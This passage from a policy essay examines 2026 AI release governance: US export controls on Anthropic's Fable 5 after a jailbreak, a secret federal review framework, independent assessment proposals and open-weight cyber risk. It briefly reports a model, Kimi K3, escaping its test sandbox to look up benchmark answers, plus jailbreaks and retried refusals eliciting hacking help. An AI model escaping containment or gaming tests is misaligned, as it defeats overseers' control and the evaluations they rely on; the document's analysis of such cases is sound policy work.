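Lutnick ended the license requirement for both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. GPT-5.6 reached the general public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI had evaluated it, with OpenAI's technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick took part in the approval process. He called it a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

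The government apparently still had a say in who could use Mythos 5 after export controls ended. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the June 30 letter, under which a license was "no longer required" for either model. Yet on July 9 only a narrow set of American organizations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had always meant to limit access, but it also wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which partners to add.

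Google let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. So within two months of the June order, all three leading US developers had involved the government before a release.

### Who saw the evidence

The case against Fable 5 began with researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. They found a jailbreak that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one instance, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Sexton writes that another company's warning reached officials who had taken no part in the government's earlier safety evaluations of the model.

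In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said of the order, which he said rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the place where the department assesses models.

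| Who | What they had seen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce officials | The Amazon findings and, by Kessler's account, a government evaluation of the risks | Anthropic, S&P Global |
| CAISI | Fable 5's old and new safeguards, which its researchers tested | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, on June 12 | A verbal description from officials, a demonstration, and a report that it took to be the basis of the order | Anthropic |
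| Anthropic, by June 30 | The Amazon report and evidence, which it reviewed with Amazon and the government | Anthropic |
| Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert | An analysis of the Amazon research | O'Brien |
| The public | The Commerce letter, through Bloomberg, and Anthropic's summary of the findings | Harvard Law Review, Anthropic |

Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the letter lacked specific details of the national security concern. Officials may have known more than they told the company. The Cato Institute goes further than Anthropic did when it describes the government's justification itself as based on verbal evidence.

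Even so, the public record favors Anthropic. In its own tests, the company found the same abilities in weaker models. Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, also found that the Amazon research showed no risk beyond those already posed by other public models. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already held that view on June 12, it is hard to see how its work could have supported a worldwide ban. Perhaps it reached that view later, or perhaps other officials had intelligence that supported the ban, but outsiders can't tell without the government's evaluation.

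The reasons for lifting the ban are almost as unclear. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop. The visible change was the stricter filter. An 18-day ban was far too much if the technique gave attackers nothing new, but if the technique revealed a serious danger, a filter aimed only at it seems a weak reason to let the model back.

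Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and a large amount of computing power. These promises could improve later reviews, but they did not make Fable 5 itself safer.

Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a scale. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on added ability. A government could adopt such a scale, but it would still have to choose the score at which to block a model.

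### Whether the government had the power

The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can send to privately notify one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Kessler told the committee that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. The government could therefore act within days of the launch, but with fewer people to question the decision.

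According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce based its letter on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about items that foreign military intelligence might obtain. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis. But the regulation is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, and Commerce applied it to every foreign person, which the firm calls unprecedented.

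Answering a prompt may not count as an export at all, because someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives its weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the bureau's authority to remote access, which suggests at least some lawmakers thought the bureau lacked it.

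The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers that Commerce might reply that giving a rival access to a model could amount to handing over the technology. The rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules don't treat sharing a compiled program with foreigners inside the US as a controlled release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat with Fable 5 a controlled release.

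An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order, and Lutnick dropped the license requirement a week later. The legal doubts matter beyond this case because the main appeal of government control is that it can bind every developer, and it can't do so reliably through a power that courts might reject.

### The secret framework

A White House official told reporters on August 3 that the framework the June order called for was ready by its August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the official would not reveal the contents. The June order had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On August 4, officials went through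 the text with a group of companies that also included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on that meeting described some of the framework's contents to reporters. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, a developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several offices would take part. The government encouraged companies to submit models close to public release rather than early versions. That makes the tests more realistic, but leaves out much of the period when a company is already using the model internally.

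The framework also excludes open models, the only kind a developer cannot withdraw after release. Part of the reason may be that a rule for American developers would not have affected Chinese open models. But the exclusion would let a company avoid review by publishing its model's weights, which is riskier than a closed release if the model is dangerous.

Keeping the text secret may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms outside the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones.

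Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that monitors abuses of executive power, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the government's first response, 132 pages long, revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld the key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides.

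The October 30 refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes. The 30 records total 60 pages, and the framework itself takes up only seven. Another 28 records are messages telling AI labs which partners officials had cleared for early access. They date from June 25 to September 17, so the government was clearing customers for at least twelve weeks. The index also suggests that the joint choice of partners starts with confidential customer lists, which companies submit to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that the cleared partners come from those lists.

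The government cited national security among its grounds for withholding the framework and wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". The exemption it used applies to properly classified information, so the framework, which a White House official had seemed to treat as unclassified in August, had apparently become classified by October. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the matter by November 6.

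### An informal veto

The Cato Institute dislikes formal licensing and considers the FDA's slow approvals a bad model for AI, but it thinks the White House's approach may be worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and under a system Congress had set up, officials would have to publish their reasons and let companies appeal. An AI developer in 2026 has no public criteria to meet, may never learn why officials objected, and has to negotiate in private to get a decision changed. Cato calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and wants Congress to replace it with a statute that covers only significant risks.

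Cato also expects that companies will face retaliation if they refuse to take part. Kessler came close to confirming this at the July hearing. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that hears this would find it hard to treat the framework as voluntary.

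Anthropic had particular reason to worry about unequal treatment. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk in a dispute over the military use of AI, and in August a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). That case does not prove that the June order was also a punishment, and OpenAI had to limit a launch that month too. But Sexton asks whether officials would have issued the same order over a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similar in ability to Fable 5. If the government had published a standard, officials could have cited it to answer that question.

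The best argument for the government's approach is that it is fast. When millions of people already have access to a model, an attacker may need less time than a hearing would take. The administration also distrusts detailed rules. Kessler said that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Another official, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said that the administration was "very intentional about not wanting the bureaucrats to define this space", since even the smartest people do not know where AI is going. This argument has some merit, as the companies' own early rules went out of date within a year or two.

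Secrecy also has a reasonable basis. Developers could train their models to do well on a published benchmark, and hostile governments could learn from it which abilities worry the US most. Thieves could use a list of the organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to decide where to look for it. A Semafor columnist suggests a more innocent explanation, that officials have not yet worked out much worth hiding. The framework is seven pages long and leaves its main terms undefined, which fits that explanation.

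These arguments justify much less secrecy than the government has insisted on. The need for speed is a good reason to let officials stop a release first and explain afterwards. Congress could allow that and still make an emergency order expire after two weeks unless officials defended it before a judge. The judge could examine classified evidence in private, as judges already do with some surveillance requests. Test questions, intelligence and customers' names need to stay secret, but the government could, without helping hackers, publish who makes the decision, how long they may take, how strong the evidence must be, and where a company can appeal.

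It had not done so by December, so outsiders cannot check whether the models VandeHei reported as rejected or pulled back were dangerous, or whether officials judged them all by the same standard.

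## The case for an independent body

An independent body could check such decisions without sharing in a developer's profits or having its own use for what the models can do. The government does have a use for models that can hack. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the June order covers, breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. A model that finds unknown flaws helps with both jobs, but if defenders get the model too, they may repair flaws that the agency wanted to exploit. The agency therefore has reasons to keep such a model from others and to overlook the risks of using it. No public evidence shows that it has done either.

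Another criticism applies even if everyone acts in good faith. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also makes the final determination under it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

### Standard, assessment and approval

A release decision involves three jobs: setting the standard, assessing the model, and approving or refusing the release. Setting the standard means choosing how much risk is acceptable and how strong the evidence must be.

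Setting the safety standard, assessing the model and approving its release call for different people. Setting the standard is largely a value judgment, since no test can determine how much risk of a blackout is worth accepting for faster software repairs. Assessing a model takes technical skill and close access to it. Someone the public can hold responsible for the result should approve the release.

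Suppose the standard allows release only if the developer shows that the probability of serious harm is below 0.1%. If the assessors put it between 0.05% and 0.2%, the approver has to refuse. A single office that set the standard, assessed the risk and made the decision could reach the opposite answer by lowering the estimate to 0.09% or raising the limit to 0.25%. If separate bodies do the work, and each records its part before the next one starts, outsiders or a court can see which number changed.

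Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do all three jobs for their own models unless a government steps in. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must decide which risks society should accept. On that view, independence matters most in the assessment, and experts should not set the acceptable level of risk alone.

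### Three designs

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would license private companies to do it. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that government, academia and civil society determine and oversee the risk thresholds together. The paper does not specify an institution, so the last row of the table describes one form that a panel with public members could take.

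| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sees the model | Does the finding bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research centres | The Pentagon | The government | The centre's staff | No, federal agencies decide |
| Private verifiers | The Commerce Department licenses them, and each developer hires one | The developer | The verifier, which can also see unredacted records and question staff | No, but it can lead to an emergency order |
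| Public panel | Elected officials | Taxpayers | Technical assessors, who report to the panel | Only if a law adopts the panel's threshold |

The research centres would include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already do AI and security work for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The Federation of American Scientists models the arrangement on FedRAMP, the federal program for authorizing cloud services, and would leave final authorization with the agencies. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access, so that a hospital or power company could at least find out whether it qualifies.

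This design makes the assessors independent of the developers but not of the government, because the Pentagon sponsors these centres and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. A sponsor with less interest in hacking would be better. The centres would mainly check whether a model has reached the classified capability threshold, so someone would still have to decide whether it was safe to release.

The FRONTIER Act has a broader test. It would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is close to the simple decision rule *p* × *H* < *b*. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident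 could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Congress would set that general standard, but each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when applying for a license. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances, and that the government can revoke a verifier's license if its work fails. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, King also prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law. But two verifiers could hold similar models to different standards in practice.

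A verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier would have another seven to judge them. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally, which a review at release would miss.

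But the verifier could not stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who alone could suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, so the burden of proof would fall on those who want to restrict a model. Sexton points out that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

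The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials could raise that number but not lower it, so if better training methods produced a dangerous model with fewer operations, the bill would not cover it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

A public panel would be best suited to setting the standard. Its members could discuss how much risk people should bear without knowing how to test a model, and the US committee that advised on recombinant DNA eventually included members of the public. Newman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety for uncertainty. If a panel set these thresholds before anyone knew which company's model would reach them first, its members would be under less pressure to favor a particular launch. A panel that met only after a model was ready would probably depend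 on the developer and the assessors to tell it what the choices were.

### How the UK's testers lost access

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, is an existing example of a body that assesses AI models but has no power to approve their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and several other countries' institutes use its testing software. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

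This became a problem in September 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, for UK safety review. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*).

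The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles the lists of early customers under the US framework. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. An official gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

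The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays an October 11 report in the Telegraph that American developers could again give the institute early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but it was closer to a month if it began with Mythos 5.1. The institute had no right to early access, so it lost that access when the US government asked the companies to hold back. The companies do not seem to have fallen out with it over its findings.

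People who want to strengthen the institute disagree about whether to give it such a right. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, would turn it into an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* would make it independent but keep it purely technical, on the grounds that regulating would threaten its status as a trusted body. Companies may show more to a tester who can't punish them. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. A law could satisfy both sides by giving the institute a right of access and giving someone else the power to halt a release.

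The British government has so far refused to make testing compulsory. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it adopted rules alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). This is a serious objection for a medium-sized country, because a developer could respond to a testing law by launching everywhere else first. The objection is weaker for the US, where the leading companies are based, or for a market as large as the EU.

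### What the EU can see and stop

The EU already has compulsory powers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test those models and reduce the dangers. The law presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

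Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's servers or by other technical means. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents leave doubt about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under Article 93 it can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

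Signatories to a 2025 code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed voluntarily, agree to have independent evaluators test such a model unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the less protected version matters because a filter can hide an ability that a jailbreak would expose.

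The Commission therefore has the access that the UK institute lacks, and it can stop a model, which American verifiers could not do. But the Act does not require developers to get approval before launch, and a recall would do little about weights people had already downloaded. Because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, a developer that offered a model only to American organizations, as Anthropic first did with Mythos 5.1, might fall outside them.

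### Can outsiders do the job?

Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and AI companies can pay them more than a public body can. The UK institute has nevertheless recruited strong technical staff at lower salaries, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that a federally funded centre can compete with industry for staff, while an ordinary government office cannot. It proposes creating such a centre at the Commerce Department, which would also avoid relying on the Pentagon. Private verification could take longer to build up. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client, so a shortage of qualified firms would delay the whole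 system.

An extra assessor also takes time. In the earlier example of an irreversible release, a six-month wait reduced the benefit by a fifth. If the benefit falls at a steady rate, a 30-day assessment reduces it by about a thirtieth, or 0.033. With an expected harm of 0.5, the assessment is worth the wait if it catches more than about 7% of dangerous models. A short review can therefore be worthwhile even if the tests are poor, but a year-long one may not be. A deadline would help, as long as the law also specified what happens when the assessors miss it. If the release then goes ahead, a developer gains by answering questions slowly. If the model stays withheld, an underfunded assessor could block it indefinitely.

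Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. But assessors rarely need their own copy of the weights. They can work on the developer's premises or through its servers, and the research centres already have secure facilities. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose narrow security rules on verifiers, who would have to describe in their reports any important limit on what they saw. Classified information is a harder problem. Sexton expects private firms to have more trouble getting it than a government agency would, so they might misjudge how much a model adds to what foreign hackers can already do.

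Capture is the most serious objection to private verifiers. A company that chooses and pays its own verifier can replace a strict one with a lenient one, and Sexton warns that verifiers could become rubber stamps. Banks paid credit-rating agencies in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

The bill has some protections against this. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the Commerce Department could order another assessment to check a finding. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But that penalty might come only after the harm, and the bill would shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Having the government assign the verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers would be safer. This would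 extend the fee that the bill already charges large developers to cover the cost of registering them. Verifiers might still go easy on a company they hoped to work for later, but a waiting period before they could take such a job would make that less likely.

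## The case for open release, and how long withholding lasts

Supporters of open release oppose letting companies, governments or independent bodies control release, because in each case a small group decides who may use a powerful model. They want developers to publish models by default and the law to punish harmful uses rather than restrict the models.

### Why release by default

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), before any model could hack like today's. He compares a model to a computer or a pen, which has so many uses that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. A regulator that wants such a guarantee has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window. The company's staff keep the full version, which they can retrain, study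 from the inside and use to build the next one. Howard argues that if AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of control fear, this difference in power becomes a danger of its own. It also gives criminals and rival states more reason to steal the weights. The US government's customer-by-customer approvals in 2026 support his worry about a few people controlling access.

Open weights can also reach defenders whom a trusted access program would miss. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, argued in October 2026 that open models help more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Open models can also cost less to run, for attackers as well as defenders. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading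 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one run through a long simulated attack on a company network at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Some safety researchers want the weights because their work involves looking inside a model or altering it, which a chat window does not allow. AISI's transparency team does this kind of work. The developer also can't change or withdraw a downloaded copy halfway through an experiment.

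Instead of controls on models, Howard proposes liability for harmful uses, disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better security for things like DNA printers. Liability does little to deter an anonymous attacker in another country, and securing infrastructure takes time, which withholding a model could provide. Howard also argues that only using a model can do harm, not developing it, but developers have to use a model to test it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that an earlier model, Kimi K3, escaped an isolated test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

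### Marginal risk

Much of the case for openness rests on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. If criminals would cause $100 million of damage in a year with today's tools, and $103 million with a newly published model, the marginal risk of the release is $3 million, even if the model looks alarming in a demonstration.

Choosing the baseline is the hard part. An open model that only matches a closed one on a hacking test may still add risk, because the closed model's developer can block misuse. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit,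 gave it. A fair baseline is therefore what attackers can get from other downloadable models and from closed models with their safeguards on.

Marginal risk also changes with time. If a rival publishes an equally capable open model in March, releasing another in April adds very little risk, while releasing it the previous September would have given attackers six extra months. Supporters of openness often conclude that withholding achieves little, since someone else will soon publish an equivalent model. Whether they are right depends on how soon that happens and what defenders do in the meantime.

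### The burden on those who publish

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit concerned with people losing control of AI. In a response to a US Commerce Department consultation, MIRI (2024) argued that the burden of proof should be on the developer, who should publish weights only if confident that this will not cause significant harm.

MIRI's main reason is that nobody can reliably establish everything a model can do, even after training. Better prompts, added software tools and further training can bring out abilities that testers missed. If such an ability is discovered after the weights are released, the developer can't recall them. Anyone with the weights can also train away the model's refusals at little cost.

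MIRI would have evaluators, including outsiders, test whether criminals could misuse a model by trying to get its help with dangerous tasks, using every feasible enhancement. If the evaluators failed and had good reason to think they had drawn out the model's full ability, the developer could have some confidence that criminals would fail too. It would be harder to rule out harm from a model acting on its own, because a model that detects a test may behave differently during it.

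For the most capable models, this standard would probably amount to a ban on open weights, since MIRI thinks current tests cover only a tiny fraction of what models may be able to do. MIRI did not want such a ban for the models of 2024, which it considered too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it saw outside research as a reason to make them more open. Howard's worry applies to later models, because a standard that no developer can meet would leave the most powerful ones with a few companies indefinitely.

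The two sides also disagree about how long control can delay the spread of capabilities. Howard thought it was impossible to stop models from spreading. MIRI also expected capabilities to spread, but more slowly. It observed that Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from December 2023, seemed to match GPT-3.5 from March 2022, and inferred that open models lagged by about two years, though the lag is now much shorter.

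### How far behind open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap in overall ability between open and closed models. For each major open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

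The lag in hacking seems to be longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it with the Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open model on the index, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This estimate dates from October 16, before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have narrowed since.

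In AISI's own tests over the summer, open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the attack result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

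Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This is probably because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. A general score can also understate the lag in a particular skill. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, but British and American government testers found it well behind the leading US models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

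Six months is therefore a reasonable lead to plan for in hacking, though a withheld model's lead may last longer. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Rivals also cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot use. AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

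### What a delay is worth

Suppose a model can find flaws in widely used software, and a rival will publish an equally capable open model in six months. Withholding the first model is worth the harm avoided during those six months, plus the later harm prevented by fixing flaws in that time, minus the benefits it delays.

Suppose attackers with the model would cause 10 units of harm a month while all the flaws are open. The harm falls in proportion to the number of flaws left, and defenders repair them at a steady rate. Selected defenders have the model from the start and begin repairs immediately, whether or not the developer releases it to everyone. General release has other benefits worth 3 units a month, so a six-month delay loses 18 units of those benefits.

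| Time to repair all the flaws | Harm if released now | Harm if withheld for six months | Harm avoided | Net value of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10 | 0 | 10 | −8 |
| 6 months | 30 | 0 | 30 | +12 |
| 12 months | 60 | 15 | 45 | +27 |

In the twelve-month case, half the flaws are still unfixed when the rival publishes. Harm then starts at 5 units a month and falls to zero over the next six months, for a total of 15 units.

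If repair takes two months, releasing immediately and withholding for six months are both mistakes. Each extra month of withholding loses 3 units of benefit and avoids harm equal to 10 units times the share of flaws still open. The developer should therefore release once that share falls to 30%, which takes about six weeks. If repair takes twelve months, the share takes more than eight months to fall that far, so the developer should withhold until the rival publishes.

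A shorter lag makes withholding less valuable but not worthless. If the rival publishes after three months instead of six, the net value in the twelve-month case falls from 27 to about 17. The early months matter most because most of the flaws are open then.

Supporters of openness would dispute the assumption that repairs go equally fast whether or not the model is released. Suppose general release brought in enough extra defenders to triple the speed of repair. The twelve-month repair would then take four months, and immediate release would cause 20 units of harm. If the developer withheld the model for six months, half the flaws would remain at release, and the larger group of defenders would fix them in two more months, with 5 units of harm. Withholding would avoid 15 units of harm but lose 18 units of benefit, so immediate release would be slightly better.

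At the other extreme, if nobody repairs anything during the delay, the same harm arrives six months later and withholding is a net loss. The case for withholding therefore depends heavily on giving defenders early access, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing does.

Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For this calculation, a flaw therefore counts as repaired only when users have installed the update.

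The software industry is also dealing with many flaws at once. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long argued for open models, reconsidered their danger after a wave of critical disclosures in October. His *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities that will take a long time to level off. He also thinks the strain on the people responding to them suggests the system is working. If he is right that the rise will last, the twelve-month row is probably closer to reality than the two-month one.

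### A weakened model in place of a withheld one

Moonshot chose a compromise between withholding Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing it intact. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily with further training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

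The company then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

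For marginal risk, the most useful comparison is with DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which Constantin reports scored 85.7% on the same test. An intact K3.1 Pro would have been a better hacking tool than V4.1-Flash. The cuts made it somewhat worse than V4.1-Flash, so on this measure its release added little to what attackers could already download.

Moonshot's own rule is looser. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and notes that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. That baseline doesn't account for the safeguards on closed models.

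The cuts may not last, either. MIRI noted in 2024 that people with the weights can train a model to regain a dangerous ability for a fraction of the original training cost. The cuts also make K3.1 Pro less useful to the defenders Moonshot wants to help. They are still better than publishing the intact model if attackers need even a few months to restore what Moonshot removed, because defenders can use that time for repairs.

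### Degrees of openness

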